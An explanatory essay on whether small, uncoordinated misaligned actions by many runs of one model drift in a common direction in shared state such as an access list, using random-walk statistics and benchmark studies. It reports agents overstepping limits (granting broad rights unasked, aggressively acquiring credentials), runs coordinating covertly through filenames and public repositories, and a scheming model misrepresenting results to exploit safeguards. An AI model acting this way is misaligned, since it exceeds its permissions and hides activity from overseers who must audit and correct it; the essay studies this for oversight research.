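# Whether uncoordinated misaligned actions by one model drift in a common direction

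## Separate runs of one model and the state they leave behind

A company can run one AI model thousands of times a day in separate sessions, and many of those sessions now edit code, settings and records that other sessions and people rely on. Some sessions make changes that nobody wanted. Even if the sessions don't communicate, those changes might add up in one direction because the same model made them all, or they might have so many different causes that most of them cancel out.

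In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, observes that many classic accounts of catastrophic AI risk focus on agents that covertly pursue one unwanted goal in many different settings, before turning to failures that need no such goal. An agent with a goal deliberately gives its actions a common direction. Whether small, unplanned misbehaviour can also have a common direction is partly a question about how models behave and partly a question of statistics.

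### One set of weights, many runs

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to text. After training, the developer copies the weights onto as many computers as demand requires. Willison (2024) reproduced a comment by Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saying that tens of thousands of identical servers load one frozen file and run exactly the same software. Clinton added that Anthropic saw nowhere that "drift" could happen, meaning that the model could not have changed since its launch. The drift that matters for accumulation is in the code or records the model works on, which can change while the model stays the same.

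Two copies of a model with identical weights can answer the same request differently. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one partly by chance. In ordinary use, the copies also receive different requests.

A *run* is one separate session of a model. Each run has its own context, the text it works from, which includes its instructions, the files it opens, the results of its commands and whatever it has written so far. It has no memory of other runs except what they left in shared files or records. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls current models "in some sense stateless" because they see only their current input, though its *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* is mostly about ways around this limit. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison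 to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. Parallel runs are more isolated than these engineers, since thousands may be working at once with no view of one another.

Separate runs can work on the same code with little contact, as in a research prototype that Anthropic described. Each session of Claude started in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment that held nothing from earlier sessions. The agents shared a code repository. An agent claimed a task by setting a lock, did the work, merged in other agents' changes, uploaded its own and removed the lock. A new session then started in a new container. The agents had no other way to communicate and no supervising agent to assign work. Each agent mostly took up the "next most obvious" problem. Nobody had told the agents what to find obvious, so any agreement about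 that had to come from the model they shared and the repository.

### What outlasts a run

*Persistent state* is anything that outlasts a run and that later runs or people build on, such as code, settings, documents or datasets. It includes a changed line in a configuration file, but not a chat answer that the reader closes and forgets. Engineers often create persistent state on purpose because the model doesn't remember earlier runs. In one experiment at Anthropic, a first agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving written material that the next session could use to continue the work. Ordinary edits also create persistent state, without anyone planning it. A later run that opens a settings file can see the setting but often not the reasoning behind it, so it has little evidence for judging whether the setting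 was deliberate or a mistake.

The amount of this shared material that runs can change is also growing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases, markets and other social systems, and suggests that interactions between agents could come to outnumber those involving people.

### A shared access list

Suppose a company keeps one access list for all its systems. Each entry permits a person, program or AI agent to do something, such as read the payroll database or deploy new code. The company has an agent that handles technical requests, and thousands of separate runs of that agent may edit the list as they work. Nearly all the edits are correct.

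A few runs add access that nobody asked for. One of them can't finish a job because an automated account lacks a permission, so it grants the account broad rights over the whole system without asking. A few other runs remove access that people needed. One of these is asked to tidy up a project and deletes the entry of an account that has been idle for months but that the finance team uses once a year. These edits stay in the access list after the runs end. After a year, the list might permit far more than it should, far less, or about the right amount overall but with many individual errors.

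The example is invented, but similar behaviour has occurred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that during early internal use, its model Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital credentials that let a program log in) and occasionally deleted files by accident. Neither observation shows which way an access list would change. The example also assumes that the model can edit such a list. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked widely inside the company but had no permission to manage access controls.

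Other organisations may be less strict. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. At a company that cannot audit every action, staff might see that the list had grown but be unable to work out which runs had lengthened it, or why.

### Which actions count

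A *misaligned action* is one that the model's developers or operators did not want and that comes from the model's tendencies, not from a lack of skill alone. The run that granted broad rights to get past an obstacle fits this definition if the model tends to do this. A run that misread an account name and edited the wrong entry made an ordinary error. Deleting the finance account could be either. The run may have misjudged the evidence that the account was idle, or the model may tend to clean up more than people ask it to, and a single edit is rarely enough to tell which.

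Developers make similar distinctions. Anthropic's April update excludes "honest mistakes" from its threat model but includes actions that raise the risk of later harm as a side effect, so an action can count even if the model intended no harm. By August 2026, the company was defining misalignment by the model's computations instead. Under the newer wording, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). This definition has the advantage of covering a model that schemes but does nothing visible. The definition by actions is more useful for studying accumulation, because only actions change the list.

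Honest mistakes also change the list. thezvi relays a remark by the AI researcher Nate Soares that a system can bring about a misaligned state through sloppiness, for instance in how it launches other agents. The company with too many open permissions has the same problem whether they were opened by mistake or deliberately. The evidence on the two still needs separate treatment, because researchers have measured ordinary errors much more than deliberate misbehaviour, and a pattern in one need not hold for the other.

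Runs are *uncoordinated* when they have no communication, agreement or shared plan. If one run edits the access list and another later reads it, that does not count as coordination unless the first run left the entry as a message. The locks in Anthropic's prototype are a limited form of coordination, since they determine only which run does which task.

Deployed runs do not always stay uncoordinated, even when their operators intend them to. Anderson recounts how OpenAI's agents, during their 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, used filenames inside a compromised software store as a hidden message board. The UK AI Security Institute also found that runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. Such messages are dangerous, but an overseer could find them. Anthropic argued in February that if a large piece of information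 capable of causing misalignment spread to hundreds of runs over a few days, some employee or automatic monitor would probably come across it. A tendency in the weights is present in every run from the start, so a search for messages between runs would not reveal it.

### Consistent goals and occasional ones

Anthropic's February report distinguishes two ways a model might have a bad goal. *Coherent misalignment* means the model pursues the same unwanted goal across a wide range of ordinary interactions, adapting its methods to each situation and taking opportunities to hide the goal. In one example, a model slightly misrepresents research results in task after task until its developers trust a safeguard too much, and the model later exploits that safeguard. *Context-dependent misalignment* means the model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of interactions. In other situations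 it would neither further that goal nor hide it.

In the access-list example, a coherently misaligned agent might add permissions that would be useful to it later and avoid changing entries that someone was likely to check. In another job that week, it might write a reassuring summary of the company's security. An agent with context-dependent misalignment might seize permissions only when a request contained an unusual combination of pressures. Another run of the same agent, asked to check the list, would report the extra permissions.

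The April update treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Anthropic suggests roughly measuring coherence by the share of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation in the model. By August, according to thezvi, the company had split the distinction into coherence, which is whether the misalignment serves some goal or set of preferences, and pervasiveness, which is how wide a range of inputs triggers it. thezvi doubts that low pervasiveness is much comfort, since the few inputs that trigger misalignment might be exactly those where the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

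The later scheme includes misbehaviour that appears on many inputs and serves no particular goal, which the February pair leaves out. Anthropic had already described a case at least close to this in February. One of several research models it had deliberately made misaligned behaved badly in ways that varied from setting to setting. The company thought "a generic propensity towards misbehavior" described this better than a coherent goal did. A habit of granting too much access whenever a job stalls would also be a propensity without a larger aim. It might appear in a great many runs, and in each of them the model would only be trying to finish the job.

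### Two answers

One answer is that the shared weights bias the edits in one direction. Every run has the same habits from training, and some of those habits favour one kind of edit over the other. Adding a permission often removes an obstacle to the current task, while removing one seldom helps to finish it. If the agent is even slightly biased towards adding, wrong additions will probably outnumber wrong removals in its first thousand unwanted edits, and again in the next thousand. This can happen even if no run has information about the others or a goal of lengthening the list. The surplus of permissions grows for as long as the company keeps using the agent and nobody corrects the list.

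The other answer is that the unwanted edits have too little in common to push the list's length in a consistent direction. One run copies an overgenerous template, another applies a security policy more strictly than intended and cuts off a whole team, and a third confuses two contractors with similar names. Because the runs share weights, they would tend to respond alike to the same input, but their inputs differ, and a tendency to add people in one situation is no reason to expect the same tendency in the next. Over thousands of runs, the additions and removals mostly offset each other, and the list fluctuates around its proper length. The list is still wrong, because errors that cancel in the total, such as a contractor who can open the payroll database and an accountant who cannot, remain uncorrected.

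Both answers can be right about the same list, depending on what one counts. For example, the total number of permissions might stay the same while the share held by automated accounts slowly rises.

Developers' arguments that their models are safe rest partly on evidence that the models have no consistent bad goal. If drift is possible, that evidence does not rule out misbehaviour that accumulates. Anderson similarly argues that safety arguments based on the absence of a coherent goal would not cover failures that affect many runs at once, though Anderson thinks such failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming. The failures Anderson has in mind begin with something that reaches many agents during use, such as a bad idea that passes between them or a trigger in a codebase they all work in. Drift would require only a tendency that the runs shared from the start.

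How the company should check its access list also depends on whether the edits drift in one direction or mostly cancel out. If they drift, someone who approves edits one at a time may find each small addition reasonable, and would notice the drift only by comparing the whole list with last year's. If they mostly cancel out, that comparison would look reassuring, and someone would discover the contractor's access to the payroll database only by checking that entry.

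## What it takes for many small actions to add up

Whether unwanted edits to the company's access list add up depends mainly on the average change a run makes to the list's excess length, and on how much the changes vary around that average. The excess length is the number of entries the list has minus the number it should have. A correct edit doesn't change it. A run's *displacement* is the signed change it makes to the chosen variable, which here is the excess length. The displacement is +1 when a run adds an unwanted entry, −1 when it removes a needed one, and 0 for nearly all runs.

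### Drift and scatter

If the average displacement is m, the expected change after N runs is Nm. This is the *drift*, and it grows in proportion to the number of runs.

The actual change will usually differ from Nm because, by chance, some groups of runs contain more additions than average and others more removals. The size of the difference depends on s, the standard deviation of a single displacement (the square root of its average squared distance from m). The difference is the sum of all N displacements' deviations from m. Squaring this sum gives the square of every deviation plus the products of all the pairs. If the runs are independent, the products average zero, which leaves N squares that average s² each. The total change therefore has a variance of Ns² and a standard deviation of s√N, called the *scatter*. Textor, Sinn and de Boer (2013), in *Analytical results on the Beauchemin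 model of lymphocyte migration*, derive the same mean and variance for any sum of independent steps that follow one distribution. They model immune cells moving through tissue, but this part of the derivation does not depend on any property of cells.

Runs that share weights can still be independent, because a habit that every run has is already part of m. Independence concerns only deviations from m. Knowing that one run added an entry must give no further information about what another run will do. Real runs can fail this condition, for instance when they all copy the same faulty template.

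If the runs are independent, drift (Nm) grows with N but scatter (s√N) grows only with √N, so any non-zero m eventually dominates. The two are equal at the *crossover number*, N = (s/m)². Below it, chance can easily reverse the effect of the average push. Well above it, the total almost certainly has the same sign as m.

Suppose a run adds an unwanted entry with probability 0.011 and removes a needed one with probability 0.009. *Random walk models in biology* (Codling, Plank and Benhamou, 2008) treats the same case as a walker who moves right, moves left or waits at each step. The average displacement per run, m, is 0.011 − 0.009 = 0.002. The squared displacement is 1 in 2% of runs and 0 in the rest, so the variance s² is about 0.02 (subtracting m² makes almost no difference). The crossover number is s²/m² = 0.02/0.000004, or 5,000 runs.

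| Runs | Drift (entries) | Scatter (entries) | Chance that the list ends up too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | about 32% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 10 | about 15% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 32 | under 0.1% |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 100 | practically zero |

After 5,000 runs, the company has had about 100 unwanted edits, with an average of 55 additions and 45 removals. An auditor who read them all would have little reason to suspect a tendency. After 500,000 runs, the same split leaves about 1,000 more entries added than removed. An agent that runs a thousand times a day reaches that point in about sixteen months.

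Weak tendencies take much longer to show, because the crossover number depends on the square of s/m. With probabilities of 0.0101 and 0.0099, m is a tenth as large and the crossover comes a hundred times later, at 500,000 runs. A developer who tested that model on a few thousand runs would almost certainly find nothing. After ten million runs, the model would have added about 2,000 surplus entries across its customers' lists, with a scatter of under 450. Palaeontologists have the same difficulty when they look for steady evolution in fossils. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) found that the mean step is often easy to estimate, except where it is small compared with the variance of the steps.

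If m is exactly zero, the edits cancel on average, but the list does not return to its correct length. With both probabilities at 0.01, the list would typically be about 100 entries too long or too short after 500,000 runs. Until somebody corrected it, this error would keep growing with √N, much more slowly than the number of runs, so the average change per run would shrink towards zero.

The formulas apply to both misaligned actions and ordinary errors, but the two can contribute very differently to the same total. Suppose that ordinary errors add an entry with probability 0.008 and remove one with probability 0.008, while misaligned actions add one with probability 0.003 and remove one with probability 0.001. Together these give the original 0.011 and 0.009. Ordinary errors then account for four fifths of the unwanted edits, but all of the drift comes from misaligned actions. A researcher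 who measured only ordinary errors in this company would correctly conclude that they cancel, but would miss the cause of the list's growth.

All this assumes that m stays the same whatever state the list is in. But m could vary with the list's state, for example if runs that build on each other's output move the list towards an attractor, or if the surroundings make additions harder to undo than removals.

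### Common pushes and task-specific ones

So far, s has covered every reason why one run's displacement differs from another's, including some that recur. An agent that is fixing a stalled deployment might nearly always grant too much access, and the same agent might nearly always remove too much when a contractor leaves. A displacement therefore has three parts:

displacement = common push + task-specific bias + variation between attempts

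The common push, m, is now an average over all the tasks the agent might get. The *task-specific bias* is the same on every attempt at a given task but differs from task to task. It averages zero across tasks and has a standard deviation of b. The last part varies between attempts at the same task, and s is now the standard deviation of this part alone.

Suppose the agent does T tasks, R times each. The common push contributes TRm to the total. Within one task, all R attempts have the same bias, so together they contribute R times that bias, with a variance of R²b². For T unrelated tasks this comes to R²Tb². The variation between attempts is independent from run to run and contributes RTs². The total therefore has

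mean = TRm

variance = R²Tb² + RTs²

Runs change the number of unneeded lines in the company's shared code, for example, more often than they change the access list. If m is 0.01 lines, b is 0.2, s is 1 and the agent runs a million times, the drift in this number is 10,000 lines however the company divides the runs among tasks, but the scatter depends on that division.

| Different tasks | Runs per task | Scatter (lines) | Drift divided by scatter |
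|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,025 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 10,050 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,236 | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,020 | 9.8 |

In a single run, the random variation between attempts is five times as large as the task-specific bias. But with 100 tasks and 10,000 attempts at each, the biases contribute 400 times as much variance to the total as the random variation does. This is because the random variation largely cancels across attempts at a task, while the task's bias is the same in every attempt. Biases can cancel only across tasks, and 100 tasks are too few for them to cancel well. With 10,000 tasks, they cancel much more completely and the common push stands out.

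If the number of tasks stays at 100, more runs cannot raise the ratio of drift to scatter above m√T/b, which is 0.5 here. For the common push to outweigh the biases, the agent needs more than (b/m)² different tasks, or 400 with these figures, no matter how often it repeats each one.

A company whose agent only ever did the same 100 tasks would still see its code change steadily. The average of 100 such biases is typically about 0.02 lines per run in one direction or the other, twice the common push. For that company this is drift in practice, since it grows in proportion to the number of runs and continues as long as the tasks stay the same. But if many companies each had their own set of 100 tasks, the code would shrink at about 31% of them. Whether a steady change counts as drift of the model or as an accident of one company's workload therefore depends on which tasks are included in the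 average.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction for benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to test models. Someone who cares only about one fixed set of questions needs to measure only the variation between attempts, but estimating how the model does on such questions in general also requires including the variation between questions, which further attempts at the same questions don't reduce. Wang also found that, in comparisons of two models on the same questions, variation between attempts usually exceeds variation between questions. That alone doesn't settle which matters more for accumulation, because deployed models may repeat similar tasks far more often than researchers repeat a benchmark question.

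Test results can be strongly correlated when problems share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems. The score's standard deviation across sets was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. Results on variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so extra variants added little information. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks drawn from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 drawn at random.

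The figures for unneeded lines imply a correlation of 0.038 between two runs on the same task (b² divided by b² + s²), which is much closer to Qiu's repositories than to the templates. With 10,000 runs per task, even this weak correlation is enough to swamp the common push. Qiu's data concern right and wrong answers, which have no direction relevant to drift, and misaligned actions may cluster by task more strongly or more weakly than those answers do.

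Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways of using a fixed testing budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and then new wordings. On a safety benchmark judged by three AI models, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Adding test items does not reduce that part, because a strict judge is strict on every item. A common push in a model's actions resembles a judge's strictness, because adding new tasks averages out the task-specific biases but not the push.

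### Splitting the errors of real models

Statisticians call b² and s² variance components and estimate them from repeated measurements under different conditions. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used this method on the errors of 16 language models. The models rated transcripts of US primary-school mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching, and Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher had raised pupils' achievement. They call the gap between the two misalignment, but the models' errors are ordinary errors of judgement, not misaligned actions.

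The main analysis by Hardy and Kim used squared errors, which discard the direction of a mistake. Across all models and prompts, the pairing of a particular transcript with a particular aspect of teaching explained 4% of the variance in that analysis. When they kept the sign of the errors, the pairing explained 12%. Hardy and Kim conclude that the models often err in the same direction on the same pairing, even when their errors differ in size. They acknowledge that some of this shared error may come from noise in the achievement estimates.

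This is evidence of a shared direction within a task. Of the three parts, it is closest to task-specific bias, since models that all overrate one lesson may all underrate the next. It doesn't show a common push, and variance shares couldn't show one, because the common push, m, is an average and variance measures only departures from the average. Hardy and Kim also standardised the ratings, which normally subtracts any general habit of rating too high. Each model rated each combination only once, so the study cannot separate variation between attempts from the most specific effects of transcript, aspect, model and prompt.

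The teaching results also show how little one can conclude from a few tasks. With four aspects of teaching, differences between aspects explained an estimated 3% of the signed error, with a plausible range of 0 to 34%. With seven aspects, the estimate was 29%.

Researchers who study AI errors often report a single ratio, which can leave open whether the errors drift in a common direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variation between attempts. This measure separates that variation (s) from the consistent part of the error, but it does not divide the consistent part into m and b.

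### Moving together without a common direction

Runs can also share influences unrelated to any standing tendency of the model. Suppose a manager adds a warning to the agent's instructions after a security scare, and for two weeks the runs remove entries from the access list too readily. Then a deadline fills the queue with stalled jobs, and the runs grant too much access. Within each period, the runs all change the list in the same direction, but different events would have changed it differently.

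Shared influences change the formula for scatter, because the products of pairs of deviations no longer average zero. If any two displacements have a correlation of r, each product averages rs², and squaring the sum produces N(N−1) of them. The variance of the total becomes

Ns²(1 + (N−1)r)

where s is again the standard deviation of a whole displacement, from all causes. The drift is still Nm. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which corrects benchmark scores for groups of related questions, likens this kind of adjustment to a sliding scale. If the questions in a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, each question counts separately.

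Very small correlations between runs matter when N is large. With r = 0.001, nobody would notice the correlation by comparing two runs. But after 500,000 runs, it raises the scatter on the access list from 100 entries to about 2,240, while the drift remains 1,000. A company could end up with 2,000 surplus entries, or 2,000 too few, even though the drift alone would have produced neither.

For large N, the scatter in this formula is close to Ns√r. It then grows in proportion to N, as drift does, so steady growth does not prove a common push. Drift can exceed this scatter only if r is smaller than m²/s², which is 1 divided by the crossover number. For the access list, this limit is 0.0002.

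That condition is stricter than most real situations require, because it assumes the first and last runs are as closely correlated as two runs on the same afternoon. The effects of a scare or a deadline eventually end. If each shock lasts a week and is unrelated to the next, the week plays the same role as the task in the three-part formula, and drift becomes visible after enough weeks. Half a million runs in one week are therefore much weaker evidence of a direction than half a million spread over two years.

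Biologists who study animal movement distinguish persistence from bias for a similar reason. Codling and colleagues describe persistent walkers, which tend to continue in the direction of their last step. Such a walker seems to be heading somewhere over a short stretch, but the influence of its first direction fades, and in the long run it favours no direction. A biased walker has a preferred direction throughout. Codling and colleagues add that walkers that are only persistent are hard to tell from those that are also biased if each biased walker has its own target.

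Correlation from shared weights is a special case because the weights stay the same from run to run. Before a model is trained, nobody knows the sign of its m, so at that point its weights can be treated as one large shock common to all its future runs. After training, the sign is fixed for as long as the company uses the model in the same way. A second model might have the opposite sign, so even if one model's runs share a direction, other models may not share it.

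### How to recognise a common direction

A company that suspects drift can see how its list has changed but cannot observe m directly. It would need to rule out several ways a list can appear to have a direction when the model has none.

An auditor who chooses the variable after seeing the data may mistake chance for drift. The auditor can count total entries, entries for automated accounts, entries per department, expired entries and dozens of other variables. If twenty such counts were unrelated and had no drift, and each had a 5% chance of showing a trend by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The auditor could also combine several counts into an index chosen because it had risen. A trend is much better evidence if someone named the variable and predicted its direction beforehand.

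Researchers on human evolution face this problem with traits that all seem to have changed in one direction. In *Through Time and Across Traits*, Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026) argue that researchers must define direction before interpreting the record, and that a claim about several traits means little unless they state which traits were candidates. Their own list includes the size of the back teeth, which did not track the growth of the brain. They count a series as directional if its mean step differs from zero, however large the individual steps are. Long trends are uncommon by that standard. They cite the palaeontologist Gene Hunt's analysis of 251 fossil sequences, which found that directional change was the best-supported explanation for only 5% (later, more sensitive methods raised this to 13%). Even these figures may be high, because researchers had probably favoured lineages that already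 showed signs of gradual change.

A common push should also act in the same direction in independent deployments. Suppose that ten companies with separate lists and different workloads use the same agent. If each list is equally likely to lengthen or shorten, the chance that all ten lengthen is about 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the lists change independently. If all ten companies began with the same vendor's template, the template alone might explain the result.

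One long history cannot substitute for several. A single company's list may record half a million runs and still be only one sample of workloads and shocks. Qiu encountered an extreme version of this problem with SWE-bench, using a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the groups in the data and seeing how much the result changes. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the intervals from this method never contained the model's true score, because there was no second repository to resample.

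Detecting a weak direction requires many separate histories. With a million runs on 100 tasks, where drift is half the scatter, each company's code has about a 69% chance of growing. Among ten companies, seven growing codebases would be a typical result, but an agent with no direction would produce seven or more about 17% of the time. Averaging the changes at 100 such companies would raise the ratio of drift to scatter from 0.5 to 5, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

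A study can fail to find drift even when drift exists. *Colonizing while migrating*, a study of embryonic cells, estimated the average velocity of 21 cells along two axes. It was 0.020 micrometres per minute on each axis, with a standard deviation of 0.062 on one and 0.078 on the other, and the study concluded that the motion was on average unbiased. That conclusion is reasonable, but with so few tracks, the study could easily have missed a small bias. Such a bias hardly matters for a cell that moves for a few hours, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that runs millions of times.

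Distance from the starting point can also mislead. An unbiased random walk still tends to move away from where it began and can stay on one side for a long time, so its graph may look like a trend. The average squared distance from the start equals the variance plus the square of the average displacement (*Mean square displacement for a discrete centroid model of cell motion*), so scatter alone can make it grow. For a biased walk, Codling and colleagues recommend measuring spread around the average position instead of the origin. For a group of access lists, this means first calculating their average signed change and then how widely the lists vary around it. If half the lists are 100 entries too long and half are 100 too short, every list has moved but the average change is zero.

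The natural baseline is therefore a walk in which m is zero. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, a study of size changes in a fossil lineage, treats the unbiased walk as a special case of the directional walk, with a mean step of zero, and fits both to the data. For the access list, an unbiased agent would have a scatter of 10 entries after 5,000 runs, so an excess of 15 would be unremarkable. After 500,000 independent runs, an excess of 1,000 would be ten times the scatter and practically impossible without a bias. If the runs had a correlation of even 0.001, however, an unbiased agent could easily produce the same excess, and the company would have to look at other companies' lists to find out whether bias or correlation was the cause.

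## The evidence that model errors are mostly scatter

The company with the access list has only one history to examine, but researchers can give a model the same task thirty times from the same starting point and check whether it makes the same mistake each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.) did this and found that the longer models worked, the more their errors varied between attempts. The paper makes no claim about how errors accumulate, and concluding from its results that unwanted edits cancel out would require several further assumptions.

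### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed the underlying idea in 2023. The "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein doubted the assumption, made in many accounts of AI risk, that intelligent entities consistently pursue one goal. People are intelligent and still undermine their own plans, and misbehaving AI models often seem to act at random.

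Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a survey of 15 people, which Hägele and colleagues also describe in their paper. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five others ranked the 60 entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

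The survey records only the opinions of eleven raters, and its question about coherence combined how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour with how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An agent that grants too much access whenever a job stalls has no fixed goal, so raters might well call it incoherent even though each of its errors would lengthen the access list.

### Splitting the error of a fixed model

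The 2026 paper used measurements instead of opinions. Statisticians normally split error into bias and variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues kept one trained model fixed and asked it the same question repeatedly. The attempts differed in the random sampling of the model's words and, in some tests, in the worked examples that came before the question.

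For each question, the bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the spread of single answers around that average. The error is the squared bias plus the variance. Error-incoherence is then

error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. At 1, its average answer is right and all the error comes from variation.

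The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. All date from 2025, and today's best models are far more capable. For the last task in the table, the researchers trained their own small models.

| Task | What the model had to do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Distance from the correct option |
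| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software problems | Share of unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) that fail |
| Model-written evaluations | Answer safety questions, for example about its own survival | Distance from the answer labelled as aligned |
| Synthetic optimisation | Imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function | Distance from the lowest point |

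Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. On SWE-bench, 30 attempts at each of 500 problems came to 15,000 runs per model.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions across all these kinds of task. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks. It is also the finding most relevant to the access list, since deployed agents often work for hours.

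The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions and higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. In the synthetic task, with models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. A larger model can therefore have higher error-incoherence but less bias in any one direction. Its errors would then accumulate into less drift, because drift is proportional to bias regardless of error-incoherence.

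The researchers also tried ensembling, or combining several answers into one. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. They present ensembling as a way to make models more consistent, but say it is impractical for agents, which usually cannot undo an action and try again.

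The ensembling result is less reassuring when actions accumulate. The actions of many runs add up in a shared access list, so variation between runs shrinks relative to the total, as it does in an ensemble, while any consistent error remains. If variation made up 90% of the error in single answers, it would make up only about 22% in averages of 32.

### What newer agents do

Agents tested in 2026 still vary a great deal between attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. Attempts varied most on tasks involving several applications, where an early difference could affect many later decisions. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested agents on reusing neuroscience data. A few tasks were difficult every time, but most errors varied between attempts, and the agents often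 made different types of mistake.

The evidence from *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) is more mixed. Twelve models each attempted 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. When a model left out a required step in a failed attempt, it often carried out that step in another attempt. For ten of the twelve models, this was true of more than half the omitted steps.

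The models failed at whole tasks more consistently than at single steps. One model, qwen3.7-max, succeeded in 58.9% of its attempts and completed 50.7% of the tasks all three times. These figures imply that it failed at least once on 36 tasks, and every time on 18 to 27 of them. Variation between attempts accounts for only about 10 to 20% of its error in completing tasks. The same calculation for gemini-3.5-flash gives about 20 to 40%. These estimates are rough because each task had only three attempts, but both models' errors were mostly consistent by this measure.

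Consistent behaviour can also be a sign of failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 agent runs. On hard tasks, agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and task, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were scoring mistakes, where the agent had given a correct answer in different words, which leaves about 36 cases of consistent failure.

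Whether a model's errors are mostly scatter therefore depends on what one measures. An agent may skip different steps from run to run but fail the task every time. For the access list, the relevant measure is the change in the number of entries, which none of these benchmarks recorded.

### From varied errors to actions that cancel

Suppose someone concludes from all this that one model's unwanted actions will not add up. The argument needs these premises:

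- On long tasks, most of a model's error comes from variation between attempts.
- Misaligned actions vary in the same way as ordinary errors.
- Errors that vary between attempts have no common direction.
- Any consistent push that remains is too small to matter over all the runs.

The measurements by Hägele and colleagues support the claim about long tasks, at least for 2025 models, but the aircraft tasks show that the claim does not hold for every measure of error.

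There is much less evidence that misaligned actions vary as ordinary errors do. Most of the tests measure skill, and a model that gets a physics question wrong or writes code that fails a unit test has usually made an ordinary error. RobertM makes this objection to the synthetic task in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post. The small models in that task have a large bias because they cannot follow the right path, and RobertM argues that this inability is almost no evidence of what a capable but misaligned system would do.

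The safety questions come closer to misaligned behaviour. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. Results on the multiple-choice versions differed between sets of questions, but error-incoherence again grew with longer reasoning. The open-ended versions had no single right answer from which to calculate a bias, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers differed from each other. All of these results concern a model's answers about what it would do, and an agent that gives varied answers about disconnection might still consistently grant too much access.

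Variation between attempts also doesn't show that errors lack a common direction. On SWE-bench, each unit test either passes or fails, so there is only one way to fail it. If a test fails in 10% of attempts, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.9. For any single test, error-incoherence equals one minus the failure rate, and it measures how hard it is to predict *whether* the model will fail.

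By the same arithmetic, a higher failure rate on a test *lowers* its error-incoherence, so the rise on SWE-bench doesn't follow from difficulty alone. This also answers a commenter under RobertM's post who called the result about length trivial on the grounds that models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

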